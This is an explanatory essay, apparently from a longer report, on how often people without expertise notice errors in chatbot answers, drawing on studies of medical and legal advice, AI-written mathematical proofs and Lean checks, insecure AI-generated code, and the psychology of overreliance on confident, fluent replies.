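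These figures measure how well people used the advice, not how often they caught errors. A participant might have reached the wrong conclusion because she believed a wrong answer from the chatbot, left out a symptom, or ignored good advice. Only the first is a missed error. The gap between how the models did alone and how people did using them still matters, because it means a chatbot's score on a medical test is a poor guide to how far a patient can trust a particular reply. Bean and colleagues found that neither test scores nor simulated users predicted where real conversations would fail.

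In 2025, doctors in Washington State reported a poisoning that seems to combine an omission with an unclear question (*Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*). A 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride out of his diet consulted ChatGPT, then replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He came to hospital convinced that a neighbour was poisoning him. The doctors diagnosed bromism, a form of poisoning that was common when many medicines contained bromide. Kopka and colleagues cite the case to show the risks of relying on AI health advice.

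The doctors didn't have the man's conversation, so nobody knows exactly what he asked or what the reply was. When they asked an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, its suggestions included bromide. The answer noted that context matters but gave no specific health warning. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, but a user would need to know that it isn't safe to eat. This man, who had studied nutrition at college, evidently didn't know that. Trying the advice didn't reveal the error to him either, because he blamed his symptoms on his neighbour.

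### Errors that specialists found in Google's summaries

In January 2026, *The Guardian* published an investigation of the health information in AI Overviews, Google's search summaries. Medical charities and other specialists reviewed examples for the newspaper and identified several serious errors. One summary recommended that people with pancreatic cancer avoid high-fat foods. According to Pancreatic Cancer UK, patients should do the opposite, because those who don't take in enough calories may become too weak for treatment.

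Avoiding fatty food is standard health advice, so a patient would probably find the recommendation familiar and reassuring. General knowledge helps people question the claim that heartburn is never dangerous, but here it would make the error harder to notice.

AI summaries about liver blood tests listed normal ranges without allowing for differences such as age and sex. The British Liver Trust was concerned that people with serious liver disease could compare their results with these numbers and wrongly conclude that they were healthy. A patient can easily check her result against a range, but she needs some knowledge of the test to realise that the range may not apply to her.

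Google responded that many of the examples came from incomplete screenshots and that the summaries linked to well-known sources. The newspaper had gone looking for bad summaries, so its findings don't show how common they are. The findings also don't show how many readers had noticed anything wrong with these summaries before the specialists read them.

### Old rules and missing questions in law

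When a law changes, more has usually been written about the old rule than the new one. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested this with an Indian statute on contracts. If a seller refuses to hand over a house, the buyer can ask a court to order the sale instead of awarding money. Judges could choose whether to order the sale until a 2018 amendment required them to, with some exceptions.

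In early 2026 the researchers gave ChatGPT, Meta AI and the search tool Perplexity 60 invented disputes based on real cases. On the two groups of questions about the basic principles of forming a contract, the systems got 80 to 100 per cent right. On the ten questions about the amendment and related developments, ChatGPT got 70 per cent right, Perplexity 60 per cent and Meta AI 50 per cent, though ten questions is a small sample. The systems also rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Meta AI gave a wrong verdict with a confidence of 9 or 10 in 31.7 per cent of the 60 cases, against 15 per cent for Perplexity and 6.7 per cent for ChatGPT. The researchers had instructed the systems to act as a senior judge and reach a definite verdict, which may have inflated their confidence.

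The same statute shows how a real citation can mislead. In 2022 India's Supreme Court held that the amendment did not apply to older contracts, but it recalled that judgment in late 2024. A reader who looked up the 2022 ruling would find that it exists and contains the passage the chatbot relied on. She would also have to check whether the ruling still stands, but a person without legal training may not know that a court can withdraw its own decision.

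John and colleagues also surveyed 380 Indian law students. Those who had repeatedly seen invented citations reported checking AI output more often than those who had never seen one, averaging 4.2 against 2.8 on a five-point scale. Perhaps bad experiences make people careful, although people who check more may also find more invented citations.

Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) compared how lay people in Britain respond to legal advice from lawyers and from ChatGPT in *Objection Overruled!*. For each of 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law, modelled on real ones from an online forum, they obtained a short answer from a specialist lawyer and another from ChatGPT. In two experiments, participants who did not know the source rated how confident they would feel acting on the advice, from 1 to 9. They gave ChatGPT's advice 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74 in the first experiment,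 and 7.08 and 6.82 in the second. Participants who knew who had written each answer rated the two about equally.

In a third experiment, 110 people judged whether each answer came from a lawyer or a language model. Given one answer of each kind, they would have correctly identified the lawyer's about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. The 288 participants across the three experiments had some ability to tell the two kinds of advice apart, but on average they were slightly more willing to act on the chatbot's.

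Schneiders and colleagues didn't check whether any of the advice was correct, so their ratings can't show whether people miss legal errors. One question they print came from someone whose council had rejected a metal fence and its colour and insisted on plain timber. ChatGPT recommended complying with the council. The lawyer answered that a fence within the height limits needs no planning permission, and that the rules do not restrict its material or colour unless the property is listed or in a protected area.

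If the lawyer was right, ChatGPT's advice would have led many people in this position to give up a fence they were entitled to build. As with the unnecessary compressor, they would have no reason to suspect the advice was wrong, because a timber fence would go up without trouble and satisfy the council.

Another question came from a tenant whose landlord had promised that a dog would be fine and then threatened eviction under a "no pets" clause. ChatGPT suggested that the spoken promise could have changed the agreement if there was evidence of it. The lawyer thought this would be hard to argue, and pointed out that the lease may allow changes only in writing, a kind of clause the Supreme Court has held to be binding. A tenant with a recording of the promise might feel safe after reading ChatGPT's answer, but from the lawyer's answer he would know to check his lease for such a clause.

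Some legal questions contain a mistake. A man's son asked ChatGPT about a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT repeated this name and described the offence as obstructing the road. A lawyer presumed that the ticket referred to section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which concerns breaches of local traffic orders. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that people without a lawyer ask the questions most likely to produce errors, and that they are especially likely to believe a wrong answer when it matches a mistaken legal theory they already held.

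Someone who knows what the right answer looks like can get past a chatbot's wrong first answer by asking follow-up questions. One of the public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* asked ChatGPT for a section of the Washington State code and got a wrong answer, but found the right one fairly quickly by "babysitting" the chatbot. A defendant without a lawyer could also ask follow-up questions, but would have trouble telling when the answer was right.

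An answer can contain no errors and still leave out the fact that decides the case. In an Open University study, chatbots gave information on the topic of a legal question, but not enough detail for people to understand and resolve their own problem. The chatbots were better at suggesting non-legal practical steps, and the paid version of ChatGPT did better overall than the free ones. Bloomberg Government's *AI Legal Misinformation Is Hurting Injury and Bankruptcy Clients* (2025) gives the example of debtors who ask chatbots which type of bankruptcy to file for. The right choice depends on a person's income, property and debts, and a debtor may not know which of these to mention.

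In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) planted legal errors to measure how people respond to them. The 450 participants reported illegal posts in a simulated social media feed and had to choose the provision of German criminal law that each post violated. Some worked alone. Others saw either an AI system's single suggestion with a short reason or a list of arguments for and against several provisions.

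Each participant with AI help saw one post with correct help and one with a planted error. The error was a near miss (such as the provision on incitement to crime instead of the one on hate speech), a provision that was too broad, or one unrelated to the post. When the AI system was wrong, people who saw arguments for and against chose the correct provision more often than those who saw a single suggestion. Their wrong choices were also closer to the correct provision, especially after near misses and suggestions that were too broad.

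When single suggestions were correct, people decided faster, but single suggestions did not improve the reasons people gave in their reports and sometimes made them worse. The task was easier in one respect than judging legal advice, because the correct provision was always among the options on the screen. A tenant reading a chatbot's reply has no such list, so if the reply omits the decisive clause, nothing prompts him to consider it.

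### Software whose advice a doctor can review

American law on medical devices treats the ability to check advice as a reason for lighter regulation. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that supports medical decisions does not count as a device, so its maker doesn't need approval from the Food and Drug Administration. Among other conditions, the software must make its recommendations to a health professional and let that professional independently review the basis for them, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software when diagnosing or treating a patient.

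In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on this rule, giving makers more freedom to offer a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate but keeping the condition about independent review. Meeting that condition involves explaining in plain language what the software is for, what information it used and how it reached its recommendation. The legal test is whether a professional could check the advice. Busy clinicians may not do so, and some follow wrong AI advice that they knew enough to reject.

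Software that gives the same recommendations to patients or their carers cannot qualify for this exemption, however well it explains them. For example, a patient taking ramipril for blood pressure could read why the software recommended potassium tablets for cramp. If the explanation didn't mention ramipril, a doctor could notice the omission, but the patient would probably think the explanation was complete.

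Patients can get medical advice from software that the FDA has never reviewed. The agency chooses not to enforce its rules for some low-risk programs, such as those that help people manage a condition without recommending specific treatment. Whether a program counts as a medical device also depends on the use its maker intends. A general-purpose chatbot that its maker does not promote for diagnosis or treatment may therefore fall outside the device rules, even though many users ask it about their symptoms.

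## Faulty steps in mathematics and hidden faults in code

A mathematical proof gives every reason for its conclusion on the page, so a reader can in principle check all of it. But the steps depend on one another, so one false step can leave the conclusion unsupported even if the rest are sound. A patient who spots two of the three mistakes in a chatbot's advice avoids some of the harm, but a student who checks nineteen steps of a twenty-step proof and skips the false one still accepts a proof that doesn't work.

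Suppose she asks a chatbot whether a whole number must be divisible by 12 whenever its square is. The chatbot answers yes and gives this proof for a number *n*:

1. The square of *n* is *n* × *n*.
2. If 12 divides a product of two numbers exactly, it divides at least one of them exactly.
3. Both numbers here are *n*, so 12 divides *n*.

The claim is false, because 6 × 6 = 36 is divisible by 12 and 6 is not. Many people would still accept the proof, because its steps are short and the obvious examples fit the claim, since 12 × 12 = 144 and 24 × 24 = 576 are both divisible by 12. The fault is in step 2, which uses a rule that holds for prime numbers but not for 12. For example, 12 divides 3 × 4 but divides neither 3 nor 4. The same proof would be correct with 5 or 7 in place of 12. To see the fault, a reader has to know that the rule requires a prime number, or be suspicious enough to try a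 few products.

The student could also have caught the error without understanding the proof, by squaring each number from 1 up to 6. This works only when the conclusion is false. If she had asked about 6 instead of 12, the conclusion would have been true and she would have found no counterexample. Step 2 would still have been false, since 6 divides 4 × 9 but neither 4 nor 9. Trying numbers would have made her more confident in a faulty proof.

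### Putting the answer back into the question

Some answers are much easier to check than the work behind them. Suppose a chatbot solves *x*² = 5*x* by dividing both sides by *x* and gives the answer 5. A student can put 5 back into the equation and get 25 on both sides. If the chatbot had given 4, she would have found 16 on one side and 20 on the other, and caught the error without reading the steps.

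But substitution tests only the answer she has. The equation has another solution, 0, which the chatbot lost by dividing by *x* without considering that *x* could be 0. Substituting 5 shows that it is a solution, but not that it is the only one. To know she has every solution, she needs an argument that there are no others, and she cannot check that argument by substitution.

A non-expert may also miss an error in the choice of calculation. Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot how likely it is that both smoke alarms in a flat will be out of action on the same night. Each is out of action on one night in 100, so the chatbot multiplies the two chances and gets one in 10,000. The arithmetic is right, but multiplying is valid only if the alarms fail independently. If both run off the same mains supply and have no batteries, a power cut stops both, and the true chance could be almost as high as one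 in 100. Unlike the chatbot, the landlord knows how he wired the alarms, but to catch the error he must also know that the wiring matters to the calculation.

### Learners and planted errors

Stevens' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025) describes an experiment in which Tiffany Li, of the Stevens Institute of Technology, and her colleagues measured how often students notice a chatbot's errors in material they have not yet mastered. They built a chatbot to help people study introductory statistics and programmed it to make a specific factual error on the topic being studied. The 177 participants, who were college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and could use an online textbook and search engines throughout. Every reply had a button for reporting problems, and the researchers paid a small bonus to encourage reporting.

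On average, learners had about a 15 per cent chance of reporting an error. That is close to the 13 per cent catch rate for low-accuracy medical answers from GPT-3, even though these learners had been told to look for problems. Some may have noticed an error without reporting it, but their practice scores suggest that most believed what they read. Learners who encountered errors averaged 25 to 30 per cent on the practice problems, compared with 60 to 66 per cent for a control group whose chatbot made none.

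Some participants decided whether to check a reply based on whether it conflicted with what they already knew. This is sensible for someone who knows the subject, but a beginner may know nothing that conflicts with the error. Others thought the chatbot knew better than they did and accepted its answers without checking. Participants who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors more often, though they may also have doubted more of its correct replies. Those who knew little about statistics had a larger drop in their practice scores when they met errors. Li suggests keeping such chatbots for later in a course, when students have learned the basics.

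Learners may notice that feedback is poor without knowing which part is wrong. *When LLMs Hallucinate* (Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of mathematics tutoring in which learners considered the feedback less useful the more hallucinations it contained, but their learning gains did not follow the same pattern.

The kind of error matters too. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined a language model's feedback on statistics exams, which in one case invented birds and fishes for a question about owning dogs and cats. The researchers expect most students to notice quickly if the model rejects an answer of 0.30 euros when the expected answer is 30 cents. They worry more about convincing but wrong explanations of statistical concepts, which they think students can hardly identify. They didn't test what students noticed, but Li's results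 are consistent with this concern.

An early study of physics students suggests that knowledge helps people judge AI answers only up to a certain level of difficulty. In *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?* (2023), Dahlkemper and colleagues showed 102 first- and second-year students several answers to questions about rolling motion, waves and fluid dynamics, in order of increasing difficulty. The researchers attributed every answer to ChatGPT but had written one answer to each question themselves. ChatGPT's own answers were all wrong, imprecise, incomplete or misleading. The students rated the researchers' answer most accurate on rolling motion and waves, but not on fluid dynamics. They saw little difference in the quality of the language, so the writing did little to help them identify the correct answer.

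### Science questions that a web search does not settle

Web access helps a reader find facts, but many scientific questions also require her to reason from facts she barely understands. GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, measures how much this matters. Rein and colleagues had specialists write the questions so that a web search would not be enough to answer them. They intended the set for research on scalable oversight, which needs questions with known answers that non-experts cannot answer on their own.

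*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises results in which highly skilled people from outside the field answered 34 per cent of the questions correctly, after spending an average of more than 30 minutes on each with unrestricted web access. Experts who held or were working towards a doctorate in the field answered 65 per cent correctly, or 74 per cent after discounting mistakes they recognised in retrospect.

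Each question has four options, so someone who guesses every time gets about 25 per cent. Suppose that a person knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest. The expected score is then

*k* + (1 − *k*) / 4.

On this simple model, the non-experts, who scored 34 per cent, could work out about one answer in eight (*k* = 0.12), and the experts, who scored 65 per cent, could work out about one in two (*k* = 0.53). These figures are only a rough guide, because people can often rule out an option or two.

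These people were answering questions, not checking a chatbot's answers, so 34 per cent is not the rate at which they would catch its errors. A checker has an explanation to follow, which could help her see the right answer or persuade her of a wrong one. Still, if she accepts a false explanation, half an hour of searching will probably not show her the mistake.

GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset that AI developers often use to test models, is weaker evidence of what non-experts can do. Non-experts score badly on it because the researchers included only questions that both expert checkers had answered correctly and most of the non-experts had got wrong.

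### Proofs that took specialists to refute

Even professional mathematicians can be non-experts on research-level mathematics outside their own specialism. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own research that they had already answered, and released the previously unpublished answers about a week later. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) explains that a question may have several correct proofs, so for now a human expert has to grade the attempts.

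The organisers first tried the questions on publicly available models. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, the models could produce a confidently worded proof for every question, but only the ninth and tenth proofs were correct. The organisers' comments on the failures show that a checker needed to know a lot to recognise them.

The second question asked for a single mathematical object that works in every case, but in some attempts the model constructed a different object for each case. Paul Nelson, who set the question, writes that the version without this requirement is much easier and has a well-known solution. A reader who understood the question could catch this mistake by checking the conclusion against it.

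In one attempt at Martin Hairer's question, the model began with a false statement and correctly deduced a false conclusion from it. Someone checking only whether each step followed from the last would have found nothing wrong, but Hairer knew that the starting statement was false.

Mohammed Abouzaid knew there had to be a gap in the two best attempts at his question before he found it, because the model had chosen a standard position for each corner and edge of a surface without discussing whether the choices were compatible. He read one attempt carefully and traced the error to a claim that one can surround the edges and the corners with regions that do not overlap. The regions have to overlap because an edge ends at a corner. Many people can see this once he has pointed it out, but few could have found it in several pages of unfamiliar notation.

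OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten questions and published its attempts on 14 February. Mathematicians had given feedback on some of them, and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that six had a high chance of being correct. Scientific American reported that others soon pointed to possible holes in at least one. On 20 February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) withdrew the claim about the second question, citing the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. OpenAI still thought the other five were probably correct. Readers refuted the proof within six days, but they included specialists who could compare it with the organisers' solution. Nelson's comments concern public models, so OpenAI's proof may have failed for a different reason.

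A checker may also correctly judge that a proof is faulty but misidentify where the error is. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) compares a valid and an invalid attempt by the AI system Aletheia at the seventh question. The invalid attempt contained two proofs, and the second depended on a well-hidden error in the first. The researchers write that an AI checker without guidance could easily object to an assumption that specialists in the area accept by convention instead.

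In June 2026, the First Proof organisers had 30 expert referees grade 39 AI solutions to ten new questions. For seven of the questions, at least one solution was correct or needed only minor changes. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that the solutions often covered routine parts in great detail but glossed over the hardest steps. Some attributed a key claim to "standard arguments" or to papers that did not contain it.

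Errors that fall mostly in the hardest steps are difficult for readers with partial knowledge to catch. Suppose a reader can judge only the 18 easier steps of a 20-step proof. If the false step were equally likely to be any of the 20, she could judge it nine times in ten. If it is usually one of the two hardest, she will usually miss it, and the careful treatment of the other 18 may reassure her.

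AI systems have improved since then. First Proof (2026) announced on 14 October that ProofCouncil, a program that an academic team built around OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model, had correctly answered nine of ten further questions. Astra alone had answered seven correctly. Wrong answers now lowered a system's score, to encourage it to give no answer when it could not find a correct one. A reader who accepted all of ProofCouncil's solutions would have been right nine times in ten, but expert reviewers still had to establish which one was wrong.

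### Code that works but is not secure

Someone who can't read code can still run a program, and ordinary use will reveal a button that does nothing, a wrong total or a crash. Other faults stay hidden until someone misuses the program or an unusual situation arises.

Suppose the secretary of a tennis club asks an AI tool to build a website where members can see their bookings and phone numbers. She logs in, finds her own details and is satisfied. But the address of her page ends in her membership number, 41, and anyone who changes it to 42 sees the next member's details, because the program never checks who is asking. She would find this out only if she tried to open another member's page herself.

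*VibeGuard* (2026) describes vibe coding, a way of working that relies heavily on such trials. People say what they want in ordinary language, accept the code without inspecting it closely and hand any errors back to the AI tool. This can work for a fault that produces an error message, but the tennis club's site produces none, so the secretary has nothing to hand back. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) lists missing authentication checks, which establish who a user is, among the prominent security problems, along with passwords and other secrets written into the code.

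*SecureVibeBench* (2025) sorts programs into those that fail their tests and three kinds that pass: those with a known security flaw, those in which a scanning tool finds new risks, and those that seem secure. The secretary could probably tell if her site didn't work, but the three kinds of working program would look the same to her in ordinary use.

In October 2026, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, published results for six AI coding agents on 450 tasks that they had built from 150 real security flaws. The agents' code worked on between 73.6 and 91.3 per cent of the tasks. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure on only 25.1 per cent, and the others did so on 16.4 to 24.7 per cent. Even for an agent with the lowest rate of working code and the highest rate of secure code, the share of working code that was insecure would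 be

1 − 25.1 / 73.6 = 66 per cent.

About two thirds or more of each agent's working programs were therefore insecure. The year before, *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) found exploitable flaws in more than 70 per cent of the working code it tested.

Benchmarks like these probably overstate the risk in everyday programs, because researchers choose tasks in which security flaws are likely. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites an analysis of 7,703 public code files whose authors credited AI tools. Python files had the highest rate of any language, with at least one detectable security weakness in 12.1 per cent of them. The true share may be higher, because automatic detection misses some flaws, but it is probably well below two thirds.

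None of these measurements directly shows how many faults non-programmers catch. The benchmarks test code from AI agents without human review, so they come closest to showing what someone gets by accepting the code unread. *Securing AI-Generated Code* cites research in which developers also skipped critical review and rated AI-generated code as more secure than human-written code, despite evidence to the contrary.

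Reports of real flaws are also incomplete. According to *VibeGuard*, researchers at Georgia Tech had traced 74 entries in a public catalogue of security flaws to AI coding tools by 20 March 2026. Like the database of AI errors in court filings, the catalogue includes only what someone noticed. A small club's website is unlikely to appear in it, even if anyone can see the members' phone numbers.

Being able to read code is not always enough to catch a fault. *VibeGuard* discusses a leak involving Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in which every line of the application code was correct. The fault was in the packaging configuration, the settings that control which files are released with a program, so a reviewer who read only the application code would have missed it.

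### What tests and proof checkers settle

A software test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. The secretary could log in as member 41, ask for member 42's page and see whether the site refuses. This takes a minute and no knowledge of programming, but she has to think of it. Tests cover only the cases someone included. The claim about 12 holds for 12 and 24 but fails for 6, so a tester who never tried 6 or a similar number would miss the error.

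A proof checker can cover every case at once. Lean, a widely used one, checks each step of a proof written in its formal language and accepts the proof only if the conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions. It would reject step 2 of the proof about 12. If Lean accepts a proof, a reader can therefore rely on it without following the steps herself, as long as the formal statement means what she thinks it means.

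Lean checks the proof, but not whether the formal statement matches the original question. If an AI system translates a student's question into Lean and writes 6 where the student wrote 12, Lean can accept a correct proof of the wrong claim. Some mismatches are harder to spot. For counting numbers, Lean treats 3 − 5 as 0, because no counting number is negative. A formal statement that involves subtraction can therefore look exactly like the one a person had in mind but mean something else.

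The most prominent dispute over a translation concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved a famous problem about whether the equations can break down. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct but found the 166-page manuscript very hard to read. A Lean version accompanied the manuscript and ran without errors, which gave mathematicians reason to think the manuscript was worth understanding.

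Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the Lean proof does not match the argument in the manuscript. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution, though one that differs from the manuscript. OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, the result holds, but the Lean check doesn't verify the argument that mathematicians have been trying to read.

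Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating every mathematical text faithfully is harder than the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop and which no program can solve in all cases. This rules out a translator that never fails. Someone can still confirm that a particular translation is faithful, but they must understand both versions.

OpenAI published hundreds more mathematical manuscripts in October 2026. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42 per cent of the results had complete Lean proofs, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts, all without Lean proofs, according to Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI*. This is what one would expect if Lean checking helps, but three withdrawals are too few to show how much it reduces errors.

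Programmers can also use proof checkers to show that a program meets a specification, an exact statement of what it should do. Suppose the secretary wants a program to alphabetize members' names, and the specification requires only that no names be out of order. A program that deletes every name meets this requirement, because an empty list has no names out of order. The specification also has to require that the list contain the same names as before.

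*SWE-Proof* (2026) tested language models on software problems that required machine-checked proofs. When a model wrote its own specification, automated graders cast three votes on whether it stated the problem correctly and faithfully. The votes split two to one on 18 per cent of the specifications, which suggests that judging a specification can be difficult even after the proof has passed.

On this point a non-expert may know something that a programmer doesn't. The secretary can say who should see members' phone numbers and whether a former member's name should stay on the list. She can check a plain-English specification against those wishes, but if the proof checker uses a formal version, she has to trust someone else that the two versions match.

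## Why people miss errors they know enough to catch

In November 2026, communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands published an experiment with people who knew *The Lord of the Rings* well enough to answer at least seven of ten quiz questions about it correctly. Most participants still missed a chatbot's false statements. They also rated a chatbot that was eloquent but wrong about as highly as one that was curt but right, according to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*.

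Ignorance probably doesn't explain all of these misses. Someone who gets seven out of ten quiz questions right would lack the knowledge to catch about three in ten false statements about similar facts. Ignorance alone could make her miss more than half only if the chatbot's errors were about more obscure parts of the story than the quiz questions were.

Suppose a chatbot's summary of The Lord of the Rings mentions in passing that Frodo threw the Ring into the fire, then describes the journey home. If asked how the Ring was destroyed, a fan would remember that Frodo refuses to give it up and that Gollum bites it off his hand and falls into the fire with it. But she may miss the error in the summary because no question prompts her to recall the scene, she is reading about the journey home, and the clause contains the right character, object and fire.

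Erickson and Mattson (1981), in *From Words to Meaning*, asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many answered two, although they knew that the ark was Noah's. Moses is similar enough to Noah for the question to make sense, so people answer it without checking the name against what they remember. Errors in chatbot answers are often similarly close to the truth.

Blanchard, Garvey and O’Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations In Organization-Backed AI Advisors*, argue that research on chatbot errors has often confused scepticism, verification and reliance. Scepticism means recognising that a reply is wrong or may need checking, which the fan described above never did. Verification means consulting another source, and reliance means using the reply in a decision. The distinction matters for measuring catch rates because a person may doubt a reply and follow it anyway,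 or follow it after checking it badly.

### Wrong answers that a little arithmetic would expose

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, of the Wharton School, gave people wrong answers that most adults can check. They used the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose short problems tempt people into a quick wrong answer. One such problem might say that a kettle and a mug cost £22 together and that the kettle costs £20 more than the mug. Many people immediately think the mug costs £2, but then the kettle would cost £22 and the two together £24. The correct answer is £1.

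The first study had 359 participants in a laboratory and another 81 online, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Some participants worked alone, while others could consult a chatbot as often as they liked. The researchers had secretly programmed the chatbot to give either the correct answer or a wrong one in a confident tone. Among the 359, those who consulted it followed its correct answers 92.7 per cent of the time and its wrong ones 79.8 per cent.

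If every departure from the chatbot's answer counts as doubt, the catch rate was 20.2 per cent and the false alarm rate 7.3 per cent. This gives

d′ = z(0.202) − z(0.073) = −0.83 + 1.45 = 0.62.

The participants were therefore only slightly better at telling the chatbot's wrong answers from its right ones than people judging GPT-3's medical answers, who had a d′ of about 0.5. The people judging medical answers often lacked the knowledge they needed, whereas most people could have found the chatbot's error by adding two numbers.

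The figure of 79.8 per cent still overstates how many people gave up a right answer, because the problems mislead people even when they work alone. A comparison with the group that had no chatbot is more informative. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) reports that people who consulted the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than that group when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. So when the chatbot was wrong, roughly 15 in 100 people who consulted it missed a problem they would have solved alone. But participants chose when to consult it. If they did so mostly on problems they found hard, they would have done worse than average on those problems without it, and the true loss was smaller.

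Using the chatbot could still pay overall. If a share *w* of its answers is wrong, the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, is

25 × (1 − *w*) − 15 × *w* = 25 − 40*w*.

Consulting the chatbot brings a net gain as long as fewer than about 62 per cent of its answers are wrong. In the experiment, about half were wrong, so people who consulted it would have come out about 5 points ahead. Someone who judges a chatbot by her overall results with it could therefore have good reason to keep using it, even though she misses most of its errors.

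Access to the chatbot also made people more confident in their answers, whether or not the chatbot was right. This matters because feeling uncertain often leads people to recheck a problem. The researchers call this uncritical acceptance of AI answers *cognitive surrender*. They distinguish it from using a calculator, where the person hands over one step but still directs the reasoning.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave found the same pattern in two further experiments, one of which put participants under time pressure. People were more likely to accept AI's wrong answers if they trusted AI more, scored lower on fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems), or scored lower on *need for cognition* (how much someone enjoys thinking things through). Need for cognition reflects inclination more than ability, so it helps explain why people who could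 work out an answer do not always do it.

### Losing the answer "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) found that access to a language model can stop people from recognising that they lack an answer, which removes a reason to look for one. They ran five experiments with 3,132 people, using questions chosen because the model got them wrong. In the replication, 44 per cent of answers were "I don't know" without the model and 3 per cent with it. Access to the model reduced the share of correct answers from 27.5 to 9.2 per cent across the experiments.

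These experiments show what people do when a model errs, which an average over all questions would hide. They don't show that language models make people less accurate in general, because in ordinary use many answers are right and copying them helps. They also don't show how often people meet questions that the model gets wrong. People scored low without the model, which suggests that the questions were hard for them too, so the results may not carry over to easy questions that a model happens to get wrong.

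With the model, people gave two thirds fewer correct answers. Some of the lost answers would have been lucky guesses, but the rest came from people who knew the answer or could work it out. These people knew enough to catch the error, but they gave a different answer when they had the model.

People who would have said "I don't know" could not have caught the error from memory, but they were aware of the limits of their knowledge. That awareness is useful because a tenant who knows he doesn't know the notice period will probably ask someone. Once a chatbot has told him a wrong one, he is likely to feel that he has already asked and not check with anyone else.

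### Is it worth checking?

Search engines make many chatbot answers easy to check, but earlier research found that people often accept wrong answers even when they have both a chatbot and web search. Accepting a wrong AI answer is called *overreliance*. In 2026, researchers studied why it happens by giving 199 people a chatbot and web search to help them answer questions, and randomly varying whether the chatbot was correct. Participants could look up other sources, so a lack of access can't explain why any of them accepted a wrong answer. Something else must have kept those who did from searching, such as the effort involved or a belief that the answer was right.

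Both play a part in a simple calculation. Let *p* be the probability, in the reader's own estimate, that the answer is wrong, *L* the loss if she acts on a wrong answer, and *c* the cost of checking. If a check would reliably expose the error, it is worth making when

*p* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a chatbot tells a man who will change planes abroad that he needs no transit visa. If this is wrong, the airline will turn him away and he will lose his £600 ticket. Finding the rule on the embassy's website takes 15 minutes, which he values at £5. If he thinks there is a 1 in 20 chance that the chatbot is wrong, his expected loss from not checking is £30, so he should check. If he thinks the chance is 1 in 200, the expected loss is £3 and he may reasonably not bother. The expected loss equals the value of his time when the chance is 1 in 120.

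Few people do this sum, but it helps to explain why someone who knows how to check an answer may not do so. Even someone careful with his money and time could miss an error because he has badly underestimated *p*. Checking also takes longer for some answers than for others. A traveller can look up a visa rule in minutes, but it can take far longer to establish that a court case does not exist.

Skipping the check is sometimes the right decision. Wharton Executive Education notes that deferring to AI may be entirely rational in well-defined tasks where it is more accurate than people. But the reader has to estimate *p* for the answer in front of her, and the answer's style can affect her estimate without being a good guide to its accuracy.

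### Fluency and a confident tone

People tend to believe statements that are easy to process, and repetition makes a statement easier to process. *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (Fazio, Brashier and colleagues, 2015) found that people rated false statements as more likely to be true if they had seen them before, even when the statements contradicted something they knew. One statement was that a sari is the short pleated skirt that Scots wear. Familiarity influenced ratings even among participants who knew that the skirt is called a kilt.

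Well-written prose is also easy to process, which may be how the eloquent chatbot in the Radboud experiment made up for its errors. The experiment didn't compare it with an equally eloquent chatbot that made no errors, so it's unclear how much readers marked it down for them. The experiment does show that people's overall rating of a chatbot is a poor measure of whether its answers are true.

A conversational style seems to have a similar effect. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar on chatbots that gave misinformation. The more conversational the chatbot was, the more people set aside the *negative machine heuristic*, the tendency to believe that machines lack human intuition and judgement. This happened even with information the researchers called "ridiculously wrong".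 Sundar attributes the effect to conversational replies seeming tailored to the user, because they address her particular question.

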